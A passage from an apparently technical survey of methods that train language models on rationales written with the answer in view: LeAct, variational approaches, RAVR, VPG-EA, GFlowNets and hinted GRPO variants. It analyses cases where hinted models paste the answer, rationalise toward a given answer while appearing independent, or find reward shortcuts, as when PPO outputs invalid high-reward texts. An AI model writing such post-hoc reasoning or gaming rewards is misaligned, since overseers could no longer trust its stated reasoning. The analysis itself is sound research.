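Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LeAct*, also learn from experts that act without explaining themselves, mainly programs that compute near-optimal poker strategies. The student, Qwen3-8B, sees a game situation and a description of the expert's strategy, and writes eight rationales for it. Yang and colleagues start from the multi-sample bound and factor the weight:

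w(z) = [p(y|x,z) / p(y|x)] × [p(z|x) / q(z|x,y)] × p(y|x)

The first bracket, exp(Δ), measures how much the rationale raises the probability of the expert's action. The second, ρ, measures how much the hinted model relied on seeing the action when it wrote the rationale. The last factor is the same for every rationale, so it cancels in the self-normalized weights. LeAct then drops ρ and ranks rationales by Δ alone.

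For questions with a single right answer that the rationale determines, this discards the entire correction. In the four-kinds example, p(y|x,z) is 1 or 0, so exp(Δ) is 1/0.101 = 9.9 for every correct rationale and 0 for every wrong one.

| Kind of rationale | exp(Δ) | ρ | Share with exp(Δ) alone | Share with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound derivation | 9.9 | 0.27 | 33% | 79% |
| Lucky error | 9.9 | 0.20 | 11% | 20% |
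| Answer first | 9.9 | 0.002 | 56% | 1% |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 9.0 | 0% | 0% |

The column for exp(Δ) alone is identical to the filtered hinted proposal. On such a question, LeAct would amount to STaR's correctness filter with more samples, and only ρ distinguishes a sound derivation from an answer-first one.

### Is it safe to drop the other half?

Yang and colleagues give several reasons why the omission does little harm in their setting. The expert's strategy is usually a mixture, such as folding 70% of the time and calling 30%, so Δ is a graded score. If the student folds 72% of the time after one rationale and 95% after another, both rationales support folding, but the first gets about 1.4 times the weight. The prompt also gives the hint only in vague terms, such as "mostly fold with occasional calls", so the student can't copy the exact frequencies, and repeating the hint isn't enough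 for a high score.

These features make Δ more informative than a correctness filter, but Δ still can't replace ρ. A rationale can score well even if it starts with the claim that folding is mostly right and then gives arguments for it.

Even with the answer fixed, ρ differs by a factor of 133 between correct rationales in the four-kinds example. This weakens the first part of the more formal argument, which is that ρ should be roughly constant when the expert's action has a high probability, because that action is the same for all candidates. The second part of the argument is that omitting ρ distorts the ranking only if ρ correlates with Δ. But when Δ is equal for all correct rationales, ρ alone determines their true order, and omitting it loses that order completely.

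A language model can score any finished text under two different prompts, as BoLT and R&B-EnCoRe both do, so ρ is less difficult to compute than the paper suggests. The stronger practical reason for leaving ρ out is that it is very noisy for long texts.

Yang and colleagues cite a check on their scoring as evidence that omitting ρ is harmless. LeAct calculates Δ from a line in which the student outputs its strategy, and they compared this score with one based on token-level probabilities. The rationale that ranked highest by token probabilities also had a positive score from the strategy line in 89% to 98% of the situations where at least one candidate did. This supports their way of measuring Δ, but both measures leave out ρ, so their agreement is not evidence that omitting it is harmless.

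They also tested whether rationales score higher merely because they quote the expert's exact frequencies. In two versions of a small poker game, rationales without those numbers scored higher on average. But redaction doesn't reliably keep the numbers out. In a variant that trained on the student's own strategies instead of the expert's, 93.6% of the hinted rationales restated the expert's frequencies, which the student had largely learned by then.

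### Poker, dice and stacked cubes

LeAct ranks the eight rationales and keeps up to two that make the expert's strategy more probable than the student's own rationales do. It then trains the student to write these rationales without the hint, followed by the expert's full strategy. It also trains the hinted version on the same rationales, then repeats the cycle.

Yang and colleagues compare this with direct imitation, which trains on the expert's strategies without rationales, and with expert iteration, in which the student writes eight answer-blind rationales and trains on the two whose strategies come closest to the expert's. The scores below are exploitability, which measures how much a perfect opponent could gain against the student, so lower is better. The three-player game uses a related measure. Leduc Hold'em is a simplified form of poker.

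| Game | Situations | Direct imitation | Expert iteration | LeAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, small | 4,000 | 0.003 | 0.087 | 0.016 |
| Leduc, medium | 47,000 | 0.024 | 0.319 | 0.037 |
| Leduc, large | 80,000 | 0.498 | 0.501 | 0.092 |
| Liar's Dice | 25,000 | 0.018 | 0.156 | 0.002 |
| Leduc, three players | 14,000 | 0.773 | 0.473 | 0.005 |

Direct imitation works best in the small and medium games, where the student can memorize the expert's strategy. LeAct wins the other three comparisons and beats expert iteration in all five. In Flop Hold'em, a game with about a billion situations, LeAct diverged from the expert by 0.0019 nats on held-out situations, compared with 0.0053 for expert iteration and 0.0145 for direct imitation. It also won chips from both when playing against them, although its lead over expert iteration was only 2.2 standard errors from zero.

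So hinted rationales outperformed answer-blind ones here, contrary to the results in mathematics. The two methods differ in more than the hint, however. Expert iteration trains on the student's own strategy after each rationale, while LeAct trains on the expert's. On the medium Leduc game, Yang and colleagues tested all four combinations, starting from the same model:

| Source of rationales | Trained on the expert's strategy | Trained on the student's own strategy |
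|---|---|---|
| Hinted (LeAct) | 0.16 | 1.06 |
| Answer-blind (expert iteration) | 1.03 | 0.44 |

Hinted rationales do better than answer-blind ones when the expert's strategy follows them, but worse when the student's own strategy does. The best combination with hinted rationales still beats the best answer-blind one, so the comparison favors LeAct as a complete method but doesn't show that hinted rationales are better in general.

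The random-ranking test isolates the selection step. On the same game, Yang and colleagues kept one hinted rationale per situation, chosen either by Δ or at random. Selection by Δ gave lower exploitability, which is good evidence that Δ carries useful information. A second result, from Liar's Dice, is harder to interpret. Exploitability was 0.439 without scoring and 0.002 after two rounds with it, and Yang and colleagues attribute the whole 219-fold difference to selection. But the figure without scoring is for the starting model, so the difference also includes the effect of two further rounds of training.

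The robotics results are mixed. In BuilderBench, a simulated arm stacks cubes, and the expert is a collection of successful attempts by frontier models. Each attempt contains one action per step instead of a mixture, so LeAct replaces Δ with a hand-made score for how closely the student's action matches the expert's, with and without the rationale. On 20 tasks that none of the frontier models had solved, the LeAct student placed 58% of the cubes correctly, compared with 48% for the starting model, 44% for expert iteration and 40% for direct imitation. On the 26 tasks with successful demonstrations, LeAct placed 35% in a single attempt, compared with 54% for the starting model. LeAct scored higher on those tasks (89% to 82%) only when the evaluation counted the best of 64 attempts at each task.

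None of these experiments ranks the same hinted rationales by the full weight, so it is unclear what ρ would have added. Mathematics would be a better test, because Δ barely varies among correct rationales there. A trainer could generate eight correct hinted rationales per problem, choose one by ρ and one at random from candidates of similar length, and fine-tune a separate model on each selection. Without matched lengths, choosing by ρ would tend to favor the shortest text.

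## Training the proposal toward the posterior

Importance weights become more even as the proposal approaches the posterior. If the hinted model sampled exactly from the posterior, every rationale would have the same weight, w(z) = p(y|x), and one rationale per question would give an unbiased gradient of log p(y|x). Variational methods therefore train the hinted model toward the posterior instead of relying on a fixed prompt, while the answer-blind model learns from the hinted model's rationales. Phan and colleagues tried this early on with wake-sleep, but their hinted model learned to paste in the answer, and they abandoned the runs. Any later method needs some reason to expect that its hinted model won't do the same.

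### Two directions of divergence

The Kullback–Leibler divergence depends on the order of its arguments. The reverse divergence, KL(q ‖ posterior), averages over rationales from the proposal, and the forward divergence, KL(posterior ‖ q), averages over posterior samples. A flexible enough proposal ends up at the posterior either way, but before that point the two directions tolerate different errors. In the egg example, the posterior gives the three correct rationales 75%, 20% and 5%, and two flawed proposals score as follows:

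| Proposal | Reverse | Forward |
|---|---|---|
| Writes only the most common correct rationale | 0.29 | infinite |
| Keeps the correct rationales in proportion, but gives a wrong answer half the time | infinite | 0.69 |

Training on the reverse divergence favors a proposal that concentrates on a few good rationales, while training on the forward divergence favors one that covers all the good ones, even if it also generates some bad ones.

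Raising the ELBO by changing only the proposal reduces the reverse divergence. In reinforcement learning terms, each hinted rationale gets the reward

log p(y|x,z) − log [q(z|x,y) / p(z|x)]

The second part penalizes rationales that the answer-blind model would be unlikely to write. In the example with four kinds of rationale, the reward is −1.3 for a sound derivation, −1.6 for a lucky error and −6.2 for an answer-first rationale. Training therefore moves probability away from answer-first rationales until their share falls to the posterior's 1%, at which point all the kinds that reach the correct answer have a reward of −2.3. A rationale that makes sense only if the answer is already known also gets a low reward, because its p(z|x) is tiny.

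This protection depends on p(z|x) staying fixed. If the answer-blind model learns to open with the answer a quarter of the time, the penalty on a proposal that does so half the time drops from 6.2 nats to 0.7 nats.

### A separate proposal that learns from answer-blind rationales

In *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, Zhou and colleagues chose the forward divergence after pilot runs with the ELBO behaved unexpectedly. They worried that the hinted model would collapse into leaking the answer. Their algorithm samples several rationales from the answer-blind model, weights each by how often a correct answer follows it, and fine-tunes the hinted model on them with the answer in its prompt. When the rationale determines the answer, the hinted model is trained only on correct answer-blind rationales, as in Korman's method.

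Training on these rationales protects against pasting because the model that wrote them had no answer to paste, not because of the direction of the divergence. In the four-kinds example, the filtered hinted proposal is 1.9 nats from the posterior in the reverse direction but only 0.8 in the forward direction, so the forward divergence penalizes answer-first rationales less. Phan and colleagues also trained their guide in the forward direction, but on its own reweighted samples.

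If every answer-blind attempt at a question fails, however, the proposal learns nothing from that question and can improve on it only by generalizing from easier ones.

The experiments simplify the algorithm considerably. The data are about 17,000 mathematics and programming problems with long rationales written by DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ, another reasoning model. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an initial reasoner and a proposal from the same base model, with no shared parameters. They list ordinary fine-tuning settings for the proposal and no number of sampled rationales, so the proposal probably learned from the dataset's rationales, not the reasoner's own. In that case, it approximates the posterior of the stronger models that wrote those rationales.

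The trained proposal then wrote eight rationales per question. They replaced the full-text importance weight with the per-token average, which removes nearly all of the correction on long rationales. For the main runs, they kept the top-ranked rationale for each question, added it to the original data and trained a final model. They ran only one round, so the proposal and the reasoner did not improve each other over repeated rounds. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

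| Base model | Original rationales | With the proposal's rationales added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 51.4 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 58.5 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.9 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 70.3 | 72.0 |

A control run on the four-billion-parameter model took the added rationales from the answer-blind reasoner. It averaged 48.2, lower than training on the original data alone. So rationales from a trained, hinted proposal beat answer-blind ones by 7.5 points, the reverse of the result for Qwen3-8B with a plain hint. The control may be unfair, because all eight answer-blind attempts at a hard question can fail, in which case the top-ranked one is also wrong. Zhou and colleagues don't report what share of either set was correct.

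The proposal seems to work on questions outside its training data. In one test, it was trained on 15,710 problems and then wrote rationales for 1,000 others. A Qwen2.5-7B model trained on those rationales averaged 45.7, about the same as when the proposal had also been trained on the 1,000 problems (45.4). A model trained on the original rationales for the 1,000 problems scored 40.4, but this comparison overstates the method's advantage because the proposal passes on what it learned from the other 15,710.

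The one rationale they print from the proposal shows no sign of pasting. It settles on the right option early, but then goes back over the wrong ones several times. The hint was a complete written solution, a kind of hint that left most expressions of doubt in place in the self-distillation experiments.

The paper reports accuracies, response lengths and training statistics, and it plots the log of p(z|x)/q(z|x,y) against length, but it doesn't estimate the proposal's distance from the posterior. Subtracting the ELBO from the eight-sample bound would give a lower bound on that distance, because the eight-sample bound always lies between the ELBO and log p(y|x). This would have taken little extra computation, since both can be computed from probabilities that the method already needs for its weights.

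### One model with two prompts

*RAVR* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses one set of parameters for both roles, with a different prompt for each. The first prompt contains only the question, while the second adds the reference answer and asks for a first-person monologue that reads like a genuine discovery and never hints that the answer was already known. Peng and colleagues found that instructions of this kind can strengthen the answer's influence.

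Lin and colleagues repeat the lemma from *ExPO* about posterior rationales and again apply it to a prompted model. As further motivation, they took 50 questions that Qwen3-1.7B had failed eight times and showed it the answers. A GPT-5 judge rated more than half of the resulting rationales as coherent, with no sign that the model had seen the answer.

Their printed example shows that such a judgment can establish little. The question is which renewable energy source has the highest capacity factor (actual output as a share of the maximum), and the answer is geothermal. Without the answer, the model put hydroelectric plants at 80–90% and geothermal at 50–60%. With it, the model noted that the reference answer was geothermal, wrote "But I need to figure out why", and lowered hydroelectric to 40–60% while raising geothermal to 60–70% and later to 80–90%. GPT-5 judged the reasoning correct and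 independent of the answer. The new figures may well be more accurate, but the model changed them to fit the answer it had been given. Repeating the test with a wrong answer would show whether the model also changes its figures to support a false conclusion.

Each hinted rationale gets a reward for how much it helps compared with answer-blind rationales z′:

R(z) = max(0, log p(y|x,z) − average of log p(y|x,z′))

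RAVR's training objective is the average of R(z) minus a penalty for divergence between the hinted and answer-blind distributions, with the penalty also multiplied by R(z). It uses no importance weight. RAVR also trains the model under the answer-blind prompt at the same time, rewarding rationales that make the reference answer likely.

The penalty resembles the one in the ELBO, but because both prompts share parameters, it pulls the proposal toward what the answer-blind model would write and also pulls the answer-blind model toward the proposal. The pull is strongest for rationales that make the answer most certain, because the penalty is multiplied by R(z). Suppose answer-blind rationales give the answer an average log-probability of −2. A sound derivation that gives the correct answer a probability of 90% has a reward of 1.89, and a rationale that simply states the answer and raises that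 probability to 99% has a reward of 1.99. This reward does not prevent the answer-blind model from learning to open with a guess, though its training on the question alone would discourage wrong guesses.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-1.7B against GRPO and DAPO, a variant of GRPO that filters out hard questions. The figures are averages over six tests of science, general knowledge and mathematics.

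| Training data | Untrained | GRPO | DAPO | RAVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossThink-QA (many subjects) | 37.2 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 44.8 |
| DeepMath (mathematics) | 37.2 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 45.0 |

The largest gain was on GPQA-Diamond, where RAVR scored 40.9 after training on CrossThink-QA and GRPO scored 35.0. But the untrained model scored 21.5 on this four-option test, worse than random guessing, so many of its responses were probably unfinished or badly formatted. Responses had a limit of 8,192 tokens, and the RAVR model wrote "wait" less often than the GRPO model, so some of RAVR's advantage could come from finishing more responses.

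The ablations give mixed support to the variational account. Without the reward for hinted rationales, the method did worse than GRPO. Removing the divergence penalty stops the answer-blind model from learning directly from hinted rationales, yet Lin and colleagues found that this slightly improved results in mathematics. They suggest that answers do little in mathematics beyond flagging errors and preventing overthinking.

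During training, they track the divergence between the hinted and answer-blind distributions. It fluctuates and then falls, and they interpret the fall as ability transferring to the answer-blind prompt. For correct rationales, this divergence equals −log p(y|x) plus the proposal's divergence from the posterior. A fall could therefore mean that accuracy rose, that the proposal improved, or that the answer-blind model learned the proposal's patterns.

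Even a direct measurement of the gap could be misleading, because the posterior changes with the model. If the answer-blind model in the four-kinds example learned to copy the filtered proposal exactly, the gap would be zero even though 56% of the model's rationales would open with the answer. A better test would compare the trained proposal with the original model's posterior. RAVR's only check for leaks counts how often the phrase "reference answer" appears, which would miss an answer stated without that label.

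### Hints for shorter reasoning, and a covariance condition

*Efficient LLM Reasoning via Variational Posterior Guidance with Efficiency Awareness* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses hints for a different purpose, to train models that already reason well to reason more briefly. Short, correct rationales are rare among answer-blind samples, and the hinted prompt in its method, VPG-EA, is meant to supply more of them. The prompt is almost word for word the same as RAVR's.

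They define the utility of a rationale as S(z) = L(z) η(z), where L(z) = p(y|x,z) and the efficiency factor η(z) is the average answer-blind length divided by the length of z, raised to a power α. Their Proposition 1 says that posterior samples have at least as much expected utility as answer-blind ones if L and S have a non-negative covariance under the prior. This follows from Bayes' rule:

posterior mean of S − prior mean of S = Cov(L, S) / p(y|x)

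When the rationale determines the answer, the condition always holds. L is then 0 or 1, so L·S = S and the covariance is (1 − p(y|x)) times the mean of S, which cannot be negative. A wrong rationale has zero utility at any length, so even a harsh length penalty cannot make a long correct rationale worth less than a short wrong one, which is how Chen and colleagues warn the condition could break.

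The condition can fail when L takes values in between. The table shows two equally common rationales at α = 0.5, the value the paper recommends.

| Length in tokens | L | η | S | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 50% | 60% |
| 400 | 0.6 | 1.58 | 0.95 | 50% | 40% |

The expected utility is 0.83 under the prior and 0.81 under the posterior, so conditioning on the answer lowers it slightly. Both efficiency factors are within the training code's limits of 0.5 and 2. At this α, a rationale four times as long must be at least twice as likely to yield the answer for the condition to hold.

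One could test the condition by computing L and S for a batch of answer-blind rationales. Chen and colleagues instead cite the fact that hinted rationales were shorter than answer-blind ones early in training. That comparison doesn't measure the covariance, and it involves a prompted model, while the proposition concerns the Bayesian posterior. They acknowledge that their proposal is an engineering approximation and their loss a heuristic inspired by the ELBO.

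In practice, VPG-EA removes the final answer from each hinted rationale and scores what is left by how much it raises log p(y|x,z) above the answer-blind average, times η. It then normalizes the scores within each group, as GRPO does, to get an advantage A(z). The loss has two parts:

−(average of A(z) log q(z|x,y)) + (average, where A(z) > 0, of log q(z|x,y) − log p(z|x))

The code treats log q as a constant in the second part, which otherwise resembles the ELBO's penalty. Chen and colleagues do this to keep the proposal from degrading toward the answer-blind model, but it also stops the penalty from discouraging pasting. The training is then ordinary fine-tuning on hinted rationales with above-average scores, without an importance weight, and it updates parameters that both prompts share.

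The scoring step is supposed to filter out leaked answers, and it does reject a rationale that relies on the answer in the prompt without repeating it. But if a rationale states the answer in its first line, removing the answer at the end leaves the earlier statement in place, which raises the score. η raises the score further if the rationale is short. A trained proposal could therefore still learn to copy the answer into the rationale. The paper concedes that the method may not stop models from finding "pseudo-logical shortcuts".

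The results are nevertheless good. The table averages GSM8K, MATH-500 and the AIME of 2024 and 2025 for two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 47.2 | 54.2 | 7,056 | 3,938 |
| 7 billion parameters | 66.9 | 69.6 | 5,400 | 3,770 |

Without the fine-tuning term, the smaller model solved 5 of 30 problems on the 2024 AIME instead of 10, and its responses were about 40% longer. Using a hinted prompt that asked for concise, direct solutions also lowered the score, to 8.

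In the listed loss, hinted rationales are the only direct training signal for the answer-blind prompt, yet these long-reasoning models became more accurate. This suggests that hinted rationales do not always harm such models. VPG-EA generates fresh rationales throughout training and keeps only those that score well, whereas the experiments that showed harm used a fixed set that had passed a correctness filter. The paper does not test answer-blind rationales chosen for brevity, so it is unclear whether they would have worked as well. It reports accuracy and length, but not the gap to the posterior or the answer-first rate.

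### Learning the posterior without a hint

*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* took an earlier route, using generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which learn to sample texts with probability proportional to a reward. Here the reward is r(z) = p(z|x) p(y|x,z), which is the posterior times the unknown constant p(y|x). Training compares a rationale z with a version z⁻ cut off partway, and minimizes

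(log [q(z) r(z⁻) / (q(z⁻) r(z))])²

This is zero for every pair only if q is proportional to r, which makes q the posterior. The constant p(y|x) cancels, as it does in the Metropolis–Hastings rule. Neither divergence is involved, and the training texts can come from any source that covers the possible texts, including a store of old samples.

For reasoning tasks, the sampler is given only the question, so it can't copy the answer and can be used directly as the reasoner. In one experiment, GPT-J learned from 50 worked demonstrations and 1,000 further questions with answers to add and subtract several numbers, using a calculator that handles two at a time.

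| Numbers in the problem | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO | GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72.1 | 30.6 | 95.2 |
| 4 | 19.6 | 13.7 | 75.4 |
| 5 (longer than in training) | 12.8 | 5.6 | 40.7 |

PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, found high-reward texts that weren't valid calls to the calculator. The paper attributes the GFlowNet's advantage to matching the whole distribution instead of concentrating on a few high-reward texts. In classifying sentences in movie reviews as subjective or objective, the GFlowNet beat supervised fine-tuning by 7 points with 10 labeled examples but trailed it by 2 points with 50.

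The paper measures divergence from the target distribution only in its random-number test, where the correct distribution is known. Training reduced it from 3.37 to about 0.0001. The rationales in these experiments were short, and the paper describes exploration as an open problem for harder ones.

*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) drops the separate proposal altogether. Its method, JEPO, uses the answer-blind model as the proposal, which makes the divergence penalty zero and leaves

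log p(y|x) ≥ average of log p(y|x,z) over answer-blind rationales

The gradient combines a REINFORCE update that uses log p(y|x,z) as the reward with a term that fine-tunes the model on the correct answer after each rationale. As in Lin and Ie's method, an attempt can provide a training signal even if it doesn't produce the right answer.

The drawback is that the bound can be loose. *RLP* (2025), which applies the same bound to predicting the next token in ordinary text, shows that it is exact only if every rationale makes the correct continuation equally likely. Suppose a tenth of a model's rationales give the correct answer a probability of 90%, and the rest give it 0.1%. The model's true success rate is 9%, but the bound corresponds to 0.2%. Averaging the probabilities of eight rationales before taking the logarithm, as JEPO's multi-sample version would, raises the bound's figure to 1.7%.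 *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* notes that a learned proposal conditioned on the answer could tighten the bound, but that would put the answer back in the prompt.

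## Hinted samples in reinforcement learning

GRPO learns nothing from a question when every response in the group fails, and on hard questions this can continue throughout training. In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that GRPO never sampled a correct response for 40.2% of training questions with a three-billion-parameter Llama model, 10.3% with Qwen2.5-7B and 1.3% with a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning.

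ExPO gets a signal from such questions through its separate fine-tuning term. Other methods put a hint in the prompt, sample a second group of responses and use those in the reinforcement learning update itself. The hint can be the answer, part of a solution, advice about how to start, or a list of answers to avoid. Whatever the hint contains, the trainer has to decide whether to compute each probability in the update using the prompt with the hint or the one without it.

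### Three ratios

GRPO multiplies each token's advantage by a ratio. The numerator is the token's probability under the current model, and the denominator is its probability under the older copy that wrote the response. Normally both see only the question, and the ratio corrects for updates made since sampling. Write h for the hint, z_t for the token at position t and z_<t for the text before it. A hinted response allows three choices:

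hint-free ratio: p_θ(z_t|x, z_<t) / p_old(z_t|x, z_<t)

mixed ratio: p_θ(z_t|x, z_<t) / p_old(z_t|x, h, z_<t)

hinted ratio: p_θ(z_t|x, h, z_<t) / p_old(z_t|x, h, z_<t)

Each token's gradient is the ratio times the advantage times the gradient of the numerator's logarithm. Training therefore changes the model's behavior on the prompt used in the numerator, and the ratio scales the change.

The hint-free ratio starts at 1 for every token, so the model trains on hinted responses as if it had written them from the question alone, which repeats STaR's bias in training with rewards. The mixed ratio trains the same hint-free behavior but weights each token by p/q, the correction that STaR omits. The hinted ratio has no sampling bias, because it trains the model under the prompt that produced the response. But it improves the model's success with a hint, which the deployed model never gets, so any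 benefit has to carry over through the shared parameters.

*Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (Nath, Lau and colleagues, 2025) uses the mixed ratio in a method called Guide. *Beacon* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adopts it for a model that answers questions about images with the help of code. The mixed ratio is also in the formula for LTE (learning from trial and error), the method in *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). SAGE, by Liao and colleagues, and HiLL, from *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), use the hinted ratio instead.

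| Method | Contents of the hint | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Guide | Advice that GPT-4o writes from a reference solution | Mixed |
| LTE | The model's own wrong answers | Mixed in the formula, but not in the code |
| Beacon | Key steps and subgoals from a correct solution by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mixed |
| SAGE | A plan that the model itself extracts from a reference solution | Hinted |
| HiLL | Advice from a second model, trained to write hints | Hinted |

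All five use hints only when an entire group has failed, and none deliberately reveals the answer, so they provide only indirect evidence about STaR's hints.

### One response, token by token

Suppose a hinted model answers the egg question with "19, since 24 − 5". The probabilities below are invented. The last three columns give the weight on each token's gradient if the response is correct, before multiplying by the advantage.

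| Token | Probability without hint | Probability with hint | Mixed ratio | Clipped | Reshaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "19" | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.019 |
| "since" | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.090 |
| "24" | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.059 |
| "− 5" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.083 |

The full importance weight is the product of the four ratios, 0.0027, and it would apply to every token. Over thousands of tokens, such products vary far too much to use. GRPO avoids this by giving each token only its own ratio, but this ignores how unlikely the preceding text was. In the example, "19" gets almost no weight while the other tokens get about full weight, although training on them only teaches the model how to continue an opening it almost never writes.

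Clipping limits the ratio to a range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. In ordinary GRPO the ratio starts at 1, so clipping has no effect until the model has changed, but the mixed ratio can start far outside the range. GRPO takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms, which removes the gradient above 1.2 for correct responses and below 0.8 for wrong ones. Tokens the hint made much more likely can therefore gain probability from correct responses but lose none from wrong ones. Tokens the hint made much less likely can lose probability from wrong responses but gain none from correct ones. Clipping therefore biases training toward hinted wording, whether or not the response was correct.

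This could explain why Guide's training diverged after about 50 steps with clipping but was stable without it. Nath and colleagues suggest instead that it diverged because clipping inflates small ratios, but a clipped term has no gradient.

Reshaping replaces the ratio r with a smoother function. Tang and colleagues use r/(r + 0.1), which gives each token's gradient a weight of 0.1r/(r + 0.1)². This weight never exceeds 0.25, so no single token can dominate the update. But reshaping also introduces bias, because it undoes much of the ratio's correction. The unaltered ratio gives "19" only 0.2% as much weight as "− 5", and reshaping raises this to 23%.

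Whether that does harm depends on the token. A token that is likely only with the hint may be a pasted answer or the idea the model was missing. The mixed ratio is the same for both, so it protects the model from copying answers but also gives the least weight to the step the model most needs to learn. When hints contain advice, such a token is more likely to be a missing idea and less likely to be a pasted answer, which strengthens the case for reshaping.

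### Results with a hint-free numerator

Guide raised the average accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on seven benchmarks to 51.0%, compared with 49.3% for GRPO. With a longer context, the gap was only 0.3 points for the seven-billion-parameter model but 3.4 points for a 32-billion-parameter model. Hinting on every question, including those the model could already solve, lowered the score to 41.0%. Nath and colleagues also found that the hint-free ratio made training unstable.

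The Guide paper proves that Guide learns faster than GRPO, but the theorem doesn't address the bias from sampling with hints, because the proof treats hinted and unhinted responses as having the same gradient direction and leaves the importance ratio out of the update.

In LTE, the prompt for the second attempt lists the wrong answers from the first and, if some responses ran too long, includes a request for brevity. Correct new responses then replace some of the failed ones. The table shows average single-attempt accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. EvoCoT, an earlier method, uses the correct answer as the hint.

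| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.8 | 44.0 |
| GRPO with a second unhinted group after failures | 36.5 | 41.7 |
| EvoCoT | 32.8 | 37.9 |
| LTE | 39.6 | 49.0 |

The second row matters because hinted methods also sample more responses. Extra samples alone explain little of LTE's gain. EvoCoT did worse than GRPO at both sizes and learned to write extremely short responses, as one might expect if a model had learned to state answers without deriving them. But Tang and colleagues used EvoCoT's original training script and suspect that it was incompatible with their base models, so these results are weak evidence against answer hints.

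LTE's code omits the correction in its formula. To save computation, it sets the hinted probability in the denominator to 1, which leaves only the token's hint-free probability. The weight is then largest for tokens with a hint-free probability of 0.1, regardless of how the hint changed their probability. Training without the reshaping function worked slightly better (40.3 compared with 39.6 for the smaller model), so the details of the weighting seem to matter little here.

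Two further ablations test the off-policy treatment. Treating hinted responses as ordinary ones, which amounts to using the hint-free ratio, lowered the score by 1.5 points. Fixing the importance ratio at 1 left the model slightly worse than before training, and Tang and colleagues conclude that importance sampling is necessary. But the gradient of GRPO's reward term comes entirely from the ratio. If the code replaced the ratio with a constant, it removed that gradient, and the failure is not evidence about how to correct for hints.

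Beacon keeps the mixed ratio and the usual clipping that Guide had to abandon. Adding hints raised its average on 13 visual benchmarks from 57.1 to 57.6, and from 57.8 to 59.0 when training also rewarded the model for using tools only when necessary. Wang and colleagues did not test other ratios.

Using partial solutions as hints avoids some of the mismatch. In *ADHint* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2025), each hinted response begins with the opening of another model's solution. The model sees the same text before each new token in sampling and in training, so only the copied tokens are off-policy. This setup can still fail. When the researchers scored hinted and unhinted responses in one group, the hinted ones earned steadily higher rewards while the unhinted ones collapsed.

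ADHint gives easier questions shorter hints, never lowers the probability of hint tokens, and adjusts advantages for the difference in difficulty. With a seven-billion-parameter vision model, it averaged 58.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 56.5% for GRPO. Three earlier methods that also supply the beginning of a solution scored between 25.6% and 51.8%.

### Keeping the hint in the loss

In SAGE, the model reads the reference solution and writes a plan without carrying out the steps. If a group of samples fails, the model tries again with a plan, then with more detailed plans if necessary. The average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 21.9 with GRPO to 23.9 with SAGE for the Llama model, from 41.1 to 42.3 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 68.7 to 70.0 for the Qwen3 model.

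Liao and colleagues tested the choice of prompt on 4,500 very hard questions. They sampled responses with the hint in both versions, then kept the hint in the loss for one and removed it for the other. Keeping it gave 59.2 and removing it gave 56.5. They mention no importance ratio for the second version, so they probably used the hint-free ratio. The mixed ratio, the main alternative, remains untested against the hinted one.

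Even if the loss includes the hint, a model can learn to rely on hints without getting better at working alone. HiLL tries to prevent this by training the hint writer. Xia and colleagues define "hint reliance" as log p(z|x,h) − log p(z|x), averaged over correct hinted responses. With p_h as the success rate with the hint and p as the rate without it, they prove that

hint reliance = log(p_h/p) + KL(correct hinted responses ‖ correct hint-free responses)

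The second term is the divergence from the filtered proposal to the posterior, which is exactly the proposal bias. In the example with four kinds of rationale, hint reliance is 4.1 nats, of which 2.2 come from the higher success rate and 1.9 from the proposal bias.

Since the divergence can't be negative, p is at least p_h × exp(−hint reliance). Xia and colleagues call this a transfer bound and take it to mean that lower reliance gives better transfer to the hint-free model. It is the same bound as the evidence lower bound for the filtered proposal, which is 1.5% in the example. However, it bounds the hint-free success rate *before* the update, so it doesn't show how much training will raise that rate.

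The hint writer's reward is the chance that a group contains both correct and wrong responses, multiplied by exp(−reliance per token/0.3). Dividing reliance by length removes most of its effect, as with the per-token weights in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*. With 500-token rationales, the example's 4.1 nats of reliance would lower the reward by less than 3%. Any hint that reveals the answer or carries out a key computation also gets a penalty.

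The transfer term nevertheless helped. HiLL averaged 24.6 for the Llama model and 44.2 for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 23.7 and 42.7 without the term. The term also led to shorter hints with less algebra. But the screening for leaks is imperfect. One hint that the paper gives as an example of conceptual advice describes a diagonal's length as "just above 25", and the correct answer is exactly 25.

SAGE took 2.3 times as long to train as GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B, and HiLL took 2.6 times as long per step, or 3.8 times on the Llama model. Neither paper gives GRPO the same amount of compute, so GRPO might achieve some of the one-to-three-point gains with extra sampling.

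### When the teacher sees the solution

On-policy self-distillation avoids hinted samples altogether, because the copy of the model that sees the solution only scores the original model's answer-blind responses. Training moves the original model, the student, toward the next-token probabilities of this copy, the teacher. In the notation used here, the loss that *VASPO* (2026) gives for the standard method is

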